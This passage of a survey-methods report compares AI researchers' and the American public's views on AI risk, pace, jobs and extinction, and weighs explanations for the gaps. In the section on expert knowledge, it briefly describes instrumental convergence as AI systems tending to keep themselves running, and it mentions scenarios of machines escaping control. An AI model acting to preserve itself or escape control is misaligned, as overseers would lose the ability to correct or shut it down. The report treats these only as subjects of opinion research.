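The public side of the comparison has a response problem too. In Pew's August 2024 survey, 91 percent of the panel members it invited took part, but this counts only people who were already on the panel. Pew also publishes a rate that includes the earlier stages. Eleven percent of people responded to the recruitment surveys, 73 percent of those invited to join agreed, and 40 percent of those who agreed were still active by August 2024. Together these give

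$$0.11 \times 0.73 \times 0.40 \times 0.91 \approx 0.03$$

or 3 percent, which is lower than the rate in any of the researcher surveys.

The public sample is still the more trustworthy of the two. People join the panel to answer surveys on many subjects, so their views on AI have little influence on whether they take part. Pew can also compare its sample with official figures and its own reference survey, and correct it for age, education, party, religion, internet use and how much people volunteer. This removes many of the differences that could matter, though it doesn't guarantee that panel members think about AI like everyone else.

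Opt-in panels use similar weights, but weights can't correct for people who click through the questions without reading them or give false answers. A December 2023 poll by YouGov and *The Economist* found that 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth, as Undark's *Survey Trolls, Opt-In Polls, and the New Era of Survey Science* (2024) reports. To investigate, Pew Research Center put the same statement to a random sample, and 3 percent of people under 30 agreed, according to *Researchers use online opt-in surveys all the time. Should they?* (2024).

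In an earlier test, Pew asked opt-in respondents whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine. Twelve percent of those under 30 said yes. Almost nobody has such a licence, so nearly all of these answers were false, and other respondents may have answered "no" without reading the question. In probability samples, Pew found very few false "yes" answers of this kind in any age group.

Careless answers distort rare opinions most. If a share *b* of respondents answer carelessly, a share *q* of those say yes, and the true share among everyone else is *p*, the poll will report

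$$(1-b)\,p + b\,q$$

Suppose 10 percent of respondents answer a yes-or-no question at random, so that half of them say yes.

| True share | Share in the poll |
|---|---|
| 2% | 7% |
| 20% | 23% |
| 64% | 63% |

The random answers more than triple the measured share for an opinion that 2 percent of people hold, but hardly change it for one that 64 percent hold. Opt-in polls are therefore more reliable for showing that most Americans think AI is moving too fast than for counting the few who hold an extreme view. They can also mismeasure common opinions if careless respondents favour one answer. WPXI reports that 48 percent of young adults in an opt-in poll wanted abortion to be illegal or legal only in special circumstances, while Pew and AP-NORC found 26 and 27 percent opposed to legal abortion.

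Random answering does not seem to have badly distorted the AI polls where it could matter most. In YouGov's poll from early summer 2026, 1 percent said AI was advancing too slowly. If a tenth of respondents had chosen at random among the four answers, at least 2.5 percent would have given that one. In the 2018 YouGov survey, 12 percent of Americans expected advanced AI to be "extremely bad" for humanity. If a tenth of respondents had chosen at random among the six options, they would account for less than 2 of those 12 points.

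Results for young people need more caution. Good Authority's *A viral poll result got debunked. People are learning the wrong lesson* notes that Pew has repeatedly found insincere answers in opt-in samples to be concentrated among younger and Hispanic respondents. This might help explain why YouGov's results by age on the pace of AI conflict with those from AP-NORC's probability sample. The polls also used different age groups, and they were about four months apart, so young people's views may have changed between them.

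## Repeated surveys and whether the gaps last

To measure whether opinion has changed, pollsters have to ask the same kind of people the same question, in the same words, more than once. Several survey teams have done this with the public and a few with researchers, but hardly any have done it with both. The evidence is therefore better on how each group's views have changed than on whether the gap between them has grown or shrunk.

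### New respondents or the same people

In a repeated cross-section, a survey team questions new respondents each time. If the result changes, people may have changed their minds, or a different sort of person may have answered. A panel study returns to the same people, which removes that uncertainty and measures change more precisely. If each survey's result has a standard error of *s*, and people's answers in the two surveys have a correlation of *r*, the margin of error on the change is

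$$1.96\, s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

The correlation *r* between people's first and second answers is zero when the second survey uses new respondents. In a panel, which surveys the same people again, a higher *r* makes the margin of error smaller. But some people drop out of panels, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

The name of Pew's American Trends Panel is confusing here, because Pew's published trends compare the totals from each survey without tracking individuals, so they work like repeated cross-sections. The Expert Survey's published trends are also repeated cross-sections. The Annenberg Public Policy Center and the Forecasting Research Institute run panel studies in the strict sense. There have also been two attempts to follow up with researchers.

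### Public concern since 2021

The longest public series comes from Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026), which lists the percentage of US adults who gave each answer to the question about AI in daily life.

| Survey | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 18 | 45 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 15 | 46 |
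| July–August 2023 | 52 | 10 | 36 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 11 | 38 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 10 | 38 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 9 | 37 |

Almost the whole rise happened in less than eight months, between December 2022 and the summer of 2023. ChatGPT was new then, and two widely publicised open letters warned about AI, but the series can't show what caused the rise. About two thirds of it came from people who had been equally concerned and excited. The 2021 question described AI slightly differently, as computer programs that learn human tasks, but leaving that year out only lowers the rise from 15 points to 14.

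Since 2023, the share who are more concerned than excited has stayed between 50 and 52 percent. People may still be more worried than they were three years ago, because someone who was already more concerned than excited can become much more worried and still give the same answer. Opinion on jobs has clearly moved. The share of Americans who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years rose from 64 percent in August 2024 to 71 percent in June 2026. The margin of error on that change is about 2.4 points.

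The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed US adults in February–March and June–July 2026, and 1,241 of the 1,330 people in the first survey also took part in the second. The table shows percentages, with the margins of error on the changes in brackets.

| Answer | Feb–Mar | Jun–Jul | Change in the full samples | Change among the same people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a negative impact on the US | 41.9 | 39.5 | −2.4 (±4.8) | −1.4 (±3.7) |
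| Government has regulated AI too little | 65.4 | 67.9 | +2.5 (±4.7) | +3.4 (±3.7) |
| Oppose new data centres in my area | 48.9 | 60.6 | +11.8 (±4.9) | +12.5 (±3.6) |

The changes in the top two rows could be due to chance. The survey was able to detect a large shift, since opposition to local data centres rose by about 12 points in the same four months. General pessimism about AI evidently didn't rise with that opposition.

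Following the same people reduced the margin on the top row from 4.8 to 3.7 points. Achieving that with new respondents would have taken about 1.7 times as many of them. The smaller margin also gives a rough idea of how many people changed their answer. By the formula above, the ratio of the two margins is the square root of 1 − *r*, so *r* is about 0.4. If a share *p* of people gave the negative answer both times, the share who moved away from it is

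$$p(1-p)(1-r) \approx 0.41 \times 0.59 \times 0.6 \approx 0.15$$

Roughly one person in seven stopped expecting a negative impact, and about as many started expecting one. Some of them had probably not changed their minds, because a person torn between "equal" and "somewhat negative" may choose different answers on different days. The total can therefore stay steady even when many people have no firm views.

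Opposition to autonomous weapons in the Ipsos polls rose by 5 points between 2017 and 2018 and then held steady. The list of countries changed, so the results aren't strictly comparable, and the latest Ipsos poll predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The nine-country survey from January 2026 can't extend the series because its question was different.

There is less to go on for pace and extinction, because pollsters have mostly used their own questions and answer options.

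### Researchers' fears and hopes

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported the first Expert Survey, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. Later rounds repeated several of its questions almost word for word. The table combines figures from that paper with the 2016 mean from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

| Researchers' answers | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
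|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Median probability of an "extremely good" outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

The median for the worst outcome has stayed at 5 percent, but researchers have become less hopeful. A single score makes this easier to see. It counts an extremely good outcome as 2, a good one as 1, a neutral one as 0, a bad one as −1 and an extremely bad one as −2, and weights each by its average probability. With the averages that AI Impacts published, the scores are

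$$2016:\; 2(0.27) + 0.30 - 0.14 - 2(0.09) = 0.52$$

$$2022:\; 2(0.24) + 0.26 - 0.17 - 2(0.14) = 0.29$$

Researchers still expected more good than harm in 2022, but by a little over half as much as in 2016. (The score treats extinction as only twice as bad as a mildly bad outcome, so it measures general optimism, not what is at stake.)

Between 2022 and 2023, the mean chance that researchers gave an extremely bad outcome fell. The share who gave it at least a 10 percent chance fell by 10 points, which is too much to be luck. But answers to the open-ended extinction question barely changed. Grace and colleagues report a mean of 15.7 percent in 2022 and 16.2 percent in 2023. Only 149 people answered that question in 2022, so the margin of error on the change is nearly 4 points. A drop of a third, to about 10.5 percent, would still have shown up, so researchers' fear of extinction probably didn't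 fall by anything like that much. It's unclear why the two questions gave different trends.

The 2019 survey doesn't fit into this series because Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, gave most respondents a less demanding definition of advanced AI. Machines only had to beat the median paid human at more than 90 percent of economically relevant tasks, rather than outperform human workers at every task. The survey's median of 2 percent therefore may not reflect a real dip between 2016 and 2022, and AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable because of differences like this. Zhang and colleagues gave the old definition to a small group and found no significant difference in their overall optimism score, but they don't report a separate test for extremely bad outcomes.

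A changed definition also weakens the evidence that support for AI safety has grown. Zhang and colleagues found that 68 percent of researchers wanted AI safety to have more priority in 2019, compared with 47 percent in 2016. (The original report gives 48 percent for 2016, and the latest report gives 49.) The 2016 question was about research "primarily aimed at minimizing potential risks" beyond what ordinary progress in AI would achieve, and it gave research on long-term existential risks as one example. In 2019, AI safety meant making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Almost any engineer could support that, so the new definition may explain some of the 21-point rise, a possibility Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

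The Expert Survey used the 2016 definition again in 2022 and still found 68 percent in favour, 19 points more than in 2016. With 167 answers in 2016 and 263 in 2022, the margin of error on that rise is about 9 points. Support for safety research therefore did grow, but the 2019 figure can't show how much of the growth had happened by then. The strongest answer, "much more", gained the most, rising from 14 to 33 percent. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave half the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems, and it made no detectable difference.

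The question also asks about priority relative to the present, so its baseline can change between surveys. If society was already doing more safety research in 2023 than in 2016, a researcher who wanted the same total amount both times would have been less likely to answer "more" in 2023. In that case, the rise understates the growth in how much safety research researchers want.

Attempts to follow the same researchers have yielded little so far. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues wrote to all 352 people from the 2016 survey. They got 84 replies and could match 49 to the earlier answers. Those 49 moved their forecast for machines that outperform humans at every task from 2062 to 2076, while the forecasts from the separate samples of 2016 and 2019 were only two years apart. Neither change was statistically significant. The team combined returning and new respondents' answers about AI's long-run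 impact, so the results don't show whether individuals became more or less worried. AI Impacts contacted people from both earlier surveys again in 2022, but didn't report in its summary how their answers changed.

### Answers from different years

Most comparisons between researchers and the public use surveys from different years. Suppose *R* is the share of researchers who hold some view and *P* is the share of the public. Setting researchers' answers from 2023 beside a public poll from 2026 gives

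$$P_{2026} - R_{2023} = (P_{2026} - R_{2026}) + (R_{2026} - R_{2023})$$

The gap today is $P_{2026} - R_{2026}$. The other term is the change in researchers' views over three years, which only a new survey of researchers could measure. For the military questions from 2019, this term covers seven years.

Pew's surveys show that comparing experts and the public at different dates can distort the gap between them, depending on how much opinion has changed in the meantime. In 2024, the share who were more concerned than excited was 36 points higher among the public than among Pew's AI experts. Using the public's answer from December 2022 would have made the gap 23 points, and using the one from June 2026 makes it 37. On jobs, replacing the public's 2024 figure with the 2026 one raises the gap from 25 points to 32, but nobody has asked the experts whether they have also become more pessimistic.

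Researchers' views can also change fast. According to Grace and colleagues, the date by which researchers gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, from 2061 to 2060. By the autumn of 2023 it had moved to 2047. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome didn't change over that period. Researchers can evidently bring their forecasts forward by 13 years without becoming more worried about the result, so we can't tell from faster progress since 2023 whether their estimates of risk have risen or fallen. AI Impacts ran its 2024 round with nearly the same questions, and those results could shorten the three-year mismatch to two years.

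### Gaps with more than one measurement

The table lists the years in which survey teams put some of the main questions to each group.

| Question | Researchers or experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Size of AI's impact by 2040 | 2025, 2026 | 2025, 2026 |
| More concerned or more excited | 2024 | Each year from 2021 to 2026 |
| More or fewer jobs over 20 years | 2024 | 2024, 2026 |
| Major AI-driven harm event by 2050 | 2026 | 2026 |
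| Never build AI with subjective experience | 2024 | 2024 |
| Long-run impact of advanced AI | 2016, 2022, 2023 | 2018, in another format |
| Should researchers work on autonomous weapons? | 2019 | Different questions |

Only the question about the size of AI's impact was put to both groups twice. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to place AI on a scale of technologies devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and April–May 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the public's from 7.18 to 7.25. The gap grew from 0.68 to 0.81 levels, but the institute's summary gives no margin of error, so the increase may not be real. The scale measures importance, so someone who expects a disaster could choose the same level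 as someone who expects a golden age.

Another question from the same forecasting panel shows a smaller gap than Pew found in 2024, probably because the panel's public isn't typical of the country or because the answer options were different. In 2026, 57.5 percent of the panel's experts and 42 percent of its public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, a gap of about 16 points. Pew's gap on a similar question was 39 points. The experts' figures in the two surveys are nearly identical, so a real narrowing would mean the public became far more optimistic in under two years. That seems unlikely, because only 18 percent of Americans in Annenberg's probability sample expected a positive impact in June and July 2026, though over ten years instead of 20.

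The question about a major harm event is worth repeating because the gap is reversed, with experts giving the higher estimate. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports forecasts, made in May and June 2026, of the chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert forecast was 62 percent, while the public's figure was 35 percent. One survey of an unusual public sample isn't enough to show that experts are more worried about accidents and attacks on this scale.

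The closest thing to a repeat of the military questions was the 2022 follow-up, in which AI Impacts gave earlier respondents some of the 2019 questions again. The published results include nothing on weapons, surveillance or trust in armed forces. Zhang and colleagues had recommended following researchers over time, because their survey measured opinion at one moment while norms in the field were still changing.

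## What may explain the gaps

Nearly all the evidence on why the two groups differ is correlational, because nobody can randomly assign people to become AI researchers and see whether their worries fade. It shows which traits and opinions go together but not which causes which. Correlations can still count against an explanation. For example, if people who expect faster progress also fear more for jobs, then expecting faster progress probably doesn't explain why experts fear less for jobs than the public does.

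### Sex and education

Most AI researchers are highly educated men. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, 81 percent of respondents described themselves as male, and 71 percent had a PhD. If men and people with advanced degrees generally like AI more than others do, a gap between researchers and the public would appear even if working on AI did not change anyone's views.

Pew Research Center published separate results for men and women, so we can work out how much of the gap comes from so many of the experts being men. The table shows the percentage of each group that gave each answer. The last column shows what the gap would be, in percentage points, if expert men and women counted equally.

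| Answer | Expert men | Expert women | All experts | Public | Gap | Gap with equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive effect on the US over 20 years | 63 | 36 | 56 | 17 | 39 | 32.5 |
| More excited than concerned | 53 | 30 | 47 | 11 | 36 | 30.5 |
| AI will benefit me personally | 81 | 64 | 76 | 24 | 52 | 48.5 |

In the top row, the average of 63 and 36 is 49.5 percent, 32.5 points above the public figure, so about five sixths of the original gap remains. On personal benefit, more than nine tenths of the gap remains.

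Reweighting the public to match the experts makes even less difference. The experts' totals imply that about 74 percent of them were men. Among US adults, 22 percent of men and 12 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, so the figure for a public with as many men as the expert sample would be

$$0.74 \times 22 + 0.26 \times 12 \approx 19.4$$

percent, and the gap would still be about 37 points. The two methods give different answers because men and women are 27 points apart among experts but only 10 points apart among the public. Whichever is used, sex explains a sixth of the gap at most. Even the expert women were 14 points more positive than men in the public.

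The reweighting may also reflect differences other than sex. Women in AI may work on different subjects from men, and O'Donovan's team found that women were twice as likely as men to name bias as their main worry (8 percent against 4). If women in Pew's sample more often studied AI's social effects, some of the 27 points may be due to their specialty.

Education is a poor explanation for the gap in worry about jobs. For Anthropic (2026), YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over on its online panel in November and December 2025. People with postgraduate degrees were nearly 10 points more likely to worry about AI taking jobs than people with a high school education or less, whereas Pew's experts were much less concerned about job loss than the public. If education were the reason for the gap, highly educated members of the public should have been less worried too.

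Americans of different parties, regions and education levels gave similar answers to most of Anthropic's questions, so reweighting for those traits would probably not change the results much. The effect of race is harder to judge because too few Black and Hispanic experts answered Pew's survey for Pew to report their results separately.

### What people know

Many researchers think the public worries because it doesn't understand AI. Another possible explanation is that experts worry too little because they don't know the case for concern. Field tested the second explanation by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with four terms from AI safety research and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI.

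One of the terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same means, such as keeping themselves running. Only 21 percent knew it well or fairly well, while 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who "had heard of" it, which is too low.) Experts who knew the term better were less likely to agree that "catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" (correlation −0.23).

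That link is weak. Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and with 111 respondents the 95 percent range for the correlation runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05. Four terms and nine statements also make 36 possible correlations, and about two of them would pass the usual test of significance by chance even if none were real.

Some of the striking percentages come from very few people. Among experts who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves), 15 percent agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", compared with 41 percent of those who didn't know it. That difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Experts who knew "instrumental convergence" were less likely to think future AI would be a tool without goals of its own (29 percent, compared with 41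 percent of the others), but the margin of error on that 12-point difference is more than 20 points.

The safety researchers in the sample are a bigger problem. They know these terms because of their work, and they probably chose that work because they were worried. Suppose familiarity and doubt were completely unrelated within each profession. The whole sample would still show a correlation of

$$r = -\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta_f\,\Delta_d}{\sigma_f\,\sigma_d}$$

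where *p* is the share of safety researchers, $\Delta_f$ and $\Delta_d$ are the differences between them and everyone else in average familiarity and doubt, and $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_d$ are the spreads of all the answers. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of the sample. They scored about 1.8 points lower than the academics and industry staff on whether the risks are overstated, and the spread of those answers was 1.2. If they scored 2 points higher on familiarity, with a spread of 1.4, the correlation would be about −0.18. In that case, eight safety researchers could account for most of the −0.23.

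Field's survey also included an experiment in which respondents read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about advanced technology, and the other was a magazine article on AI that didn't mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance, and the effect of the warnings wasn't clearly different from that of the magazine article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. It also tested only a few minutes of reading, which is a weak substitute for knowing a field.

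Even if Field is right about experts, the same pattern can't explain why the public is more worried than experts are. Most members of the public presumably know less about instrumental convergence than researchers do, so if unfamiliarity made people less concerned, the public would be less worried than researchers.

The remaining explanation, which many researchers prefer, is that the public is worried because it knows too little. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that scientists and officials have often blamed public mistrust of a new technology on ignorance, and that social research has found this explanation flawed. The data on AI partly support their objection. In Anthropic's survey, three quarters of Americans thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, so they had some idea of what it can do. But even for the tasks at which people rated AI most capable, nearly half wanted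 no AI involvement in their own work.

People may also dislike having no choice about AI. Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, suggested this in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin. Nearly 80 percent of Pew's experts thought people in the United States interact with AI at least several times a day, compared with 27 percent of US adults. Yam says people often don't know when they are dealing with AI, whereas they chose to use the internet. In 1999, when about 40 percent of Americans were online, 62 percent told Pew they liked having access to so much information.

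The difference between 80 and 27 percent suggests that the public knows less about where companies use AI. But someone who wants more control over AI might be alarmed to learn that companies already use it in many more places.

### Expecting more from AI

AI researchers and the public may be imagining different technologies when they answer surveys. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a report written for Anthropic, compared the company's staff with US adults. Ninety-one percent of staff and 39 percent of US adults expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Park (2026) writes in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the report, that staff and US adults had similar views of what AI could already do and disagreed mostly about the next few years.

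Both surveys took place in August 2026. The pollster Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in panel and asked roughly half of them about 2030. Anthropic polled its own employees, and 1,334 answered. They came from every department, so they aren't a sample of AI researchers. People who expect a great deal from AI may also be more likely to join such a company.

Sacher's team left out "don't know" answers, which makes the gap look smaller than it might otherwise. Only the public could choose that answer, and between 12 and 21 percent did, depending on the question. If those answers are counted, the share of adults who expected a Nobel-level discovery falls from 39 percent to between 31 and 34 percent. The public's expectations may also be changing quickly. Park reports that when Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in September, the 39 percent figure had risen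 to 44 percent.

Anthropic's staff and US workers also differed on how much of their own work AI could do. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80 percent of their current work by 2030, compared with 5 percent of US workers. On average, staff thought AI could do 75 percent of their work, while US workers thought it could do 28 percent.

Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median answers implied US economic growth in 2030 of 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public. These figures are the model's results if each group is right about AI, not the respondents' own growth forecasts. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

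People who expect that much growth have an obvious reason to be enthusiastic, but expecting more from AI doesn't make people less worried about jobs. In both groups, those who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. On that basis, staff should expect more unemployment than the public does, because they expect AI to do far more. Pew's experts, however, were less likely than the public to expect fewer jobs. Pew asked a different group a different question two years earlier, in 2024, so the two results don't contradict each other, but high expectations of AI can't easily explain why the experts were less worried about jobs.

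The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 results fit the same idea. Its experts rated AI as a more important technology than the public did, and gave higher figures for both a positive effect on the country and a major harm event. A group that expects AI to become more powerful can expect both larger benefits and larger accidents without contradiction.

### Using AI every day

Daily experience with AI may be one reason for the higher expectations. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August 2026 AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools. Sacher and colleagues found that, among people who use AI at work, 59 percent of Anthropic's staff said a task takes them a quarter of the time or less with AI, compared with 26 percent of US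 adults.

Experience with AI may shape opinion. In Anthropic's survey of the public, people who used AI heavily answered more like experts. About 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and in their personal lives, and they worried less than others about every harm the survey listed. They were also less inclined to slow or stop AI development, yet 74 percent of them wanted the government involved in AI, compared with 71 percent of all respondents. Pew's experts were likewise far more optimistic than the public but held similar views on regulation.

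But heavy users were more often young, male and college-educated, and nearly two thirds said they take up new technology early, compared with 30 percent of the public. Anthropic thinks their lower worry probably reflects the outlook of early adopters. Heavy users may have started using AI because they already liked it.

The evidence on pauses is also inconsistent. In Just Capital's poll, daily AI users were *more* likely than average to support pausing or slowing AI. The poll's question mentioned careful evaluation of models, which may appeal to people who depend on them, and its daily users were probably a broader group than the 6 percent. It is unclear whether using AI makes people less willing to slow it down, and will be until a pollster asks the same people both questions.

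### Employers and trust

People who earn their living from AI have reasons to think well of it. If money were the main cause of the gap, company researchers should be the most optimistic and university researchers should be closer to the public.

The first part of that prediction holds. In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, researchers in companies were more likely than others to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Pew's company experts were also somewhat more positive than its university experts about AI's effect on the country. But if Pew had surveyed only university experts, the gap between experts and the public would still have been 38 points, instead of 39.

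University researchers also have an interest in AI's success, since their grants, students and reputations may depend on it. Comparing researchers by employer can test whether working for a company affects their views, but not whether having a career in AI does.

Company researchers were more relaxed about some risks, but not all. Seven percent named hype as their main worry, compared with 4 percent of other researchers, and 9 percent named the effect on jobs, compared with 7 percent, though the difference on jobs could be due to chance. Hardly any named damage to the environment, compared with 2 percent of university researchers. Researchers in companies, universities and the public sector were about equally likely to say that most people don't understand AI's potential risks.

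Experts' views differ most by employer on whether to trust companies. In Pew's survey, experts at companies had much more confidence in US companies than experts at universities did. The university experts shared the public's distrust of companies but not its pessimism about AI, so distrust of companies is unlikely to explain the gap in optimism between experts and the public.

Low trust in AI companies may help explain why the public doesn't share researchers' optimism. In Anthropic's survey, 15 percent of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution on the list. The federal government and international bodies each got 20 percent, and independent experts got 43 percent. Much of what the public hears about AI's benefits comes from companies that sell AI, and people may discount the message for that reason. Nobody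 has tested this by giving people the same forecast from a company and from a university.

Distrusting AI companies also doesn't necessarily mean supporting a slowdown. When Anthropic asked Americans to choose the three best ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity, 47 percent chose making companies legally liable for harm, 44 percent chose putting safety before growth, and 27 percent chose slowing development for safety. Others may have supported a slowdown without putting it in their top three, but many people who distrust AI companies would evidently start by making them liable for harm.

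### Belief in general AI

Researchers are divided over whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. O'Donovan and colleagues found that 51 percent thought it was, 24 percent disagreed and 25 percent took neither side. Their questionnaire didn't define AGI, so some of the division may come from researchers understanding the term differently.

The researchers who thought AGI inevitable had different worries from those who didn't. Two percent named hype as their main worry, compared with 10 percent of those who disagreed. They were more likely to name privacy (5 percent against 2 percent). They were also more likely to name existential risk or alignment, though only about one in twenty did. Yet they were much more likely to agree that AI should be developed as quickly as possible.

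The same belief goes with more fear of extinction and more desire for speed, but the two could come from different people. If 5 percent of believers worry mainly about extinction or alignment, the other 95 percent can easily produce a majority for faster development. Some may also think that a delay achieves nothing if AGI will arrive anyway. Others may be enthusiasts who both want and expect AGI.

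Among Field's experts, those who wanted AGI sooner tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated. But at least a fifth of the experts must have agreed both that these risks are overstated and that technical researchers should be concerned about them, because 43 percent agreed with the first statement and 77 percent with the second.

Belief in AGI helps explain why researchers disagree with each other. It is less useful for explaining their disagreements with the public, because no survey in this comparison has answers from both groups on whether AGI is inevitable. If the answers to Anthropic's questions are a guide, the public expects less from AI than the people building it do. Researchers who expected less from AI were also less concerned about extinction, so lower expectations should make the public less worried about it too.

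### Which causes fit which gap

High expectations, knowledge of safety research and belief in AGI should all make researchers more afraid of extinction than the public, but the German ratings show the opposite. A better explanation for this catastrophe gap may be that people who see little benefit in AI tend to rate all its risks as high. This tendency was stronger among the German public than among the experts, and it could raise the public's ratings even for a scenario that few people have thought about.

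Films may also contribute. Yam told Wiblin that a notable share of the people who described AI's risks in their own words mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*. If such stories matter, the gap between the public and researchers should be widest on machines that escape control or destroy humanity, as it was in Germany, and narrower on crime or biased decisions. But researchers have seen the same films, so films can explain the gap only if researchers have some reason to discount them. They might do so because they know how AI systems work, but among O'Donovan's respondents, those who expected the most from AI were more likely to worry about extinction.

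Almost all the factors that make researchers optimistic about AI wrongly predict that they would support its military use. Researchers are mostly optimistic men, but they strongly opposed work on autonomous weapons in 2019. In 2024, researchers surveyed by O'Donovan and colleagues were also much less enthusiastic about government funding for military AI than for healthcare or education. Researchers' low trust in armed forces and the possibility that they might have to do the work themselves fit these results better than any of the causes that apply to AI in general.

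Researchers and the public could disagree about a pause even if they agreed about the danger. Suppose two people agree that a one-year pause would prevent harm worth 10 points on some scale. If one expects AI to bring benefits worth 15 points in that year and the other expects 5, only the second should want the pause. Researchers expect much more benefit from AI than the public does, so they see a delay as a greater loss. This would also explain why the groups can agree on regulation but differ on pace, since many rules would preserve most of the benefits.

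Expected benefits are the best fit among the available explanations, but the evidence is indirect. A direct test would ask researchers and the public how much benefit they think people would lose from a year's delay, how much harm it would prevent, and whether they want one. If researchers and members of the public who gave the same answers to the first two questions still differed on the third, expected benefits couldn't be the whole explanation.
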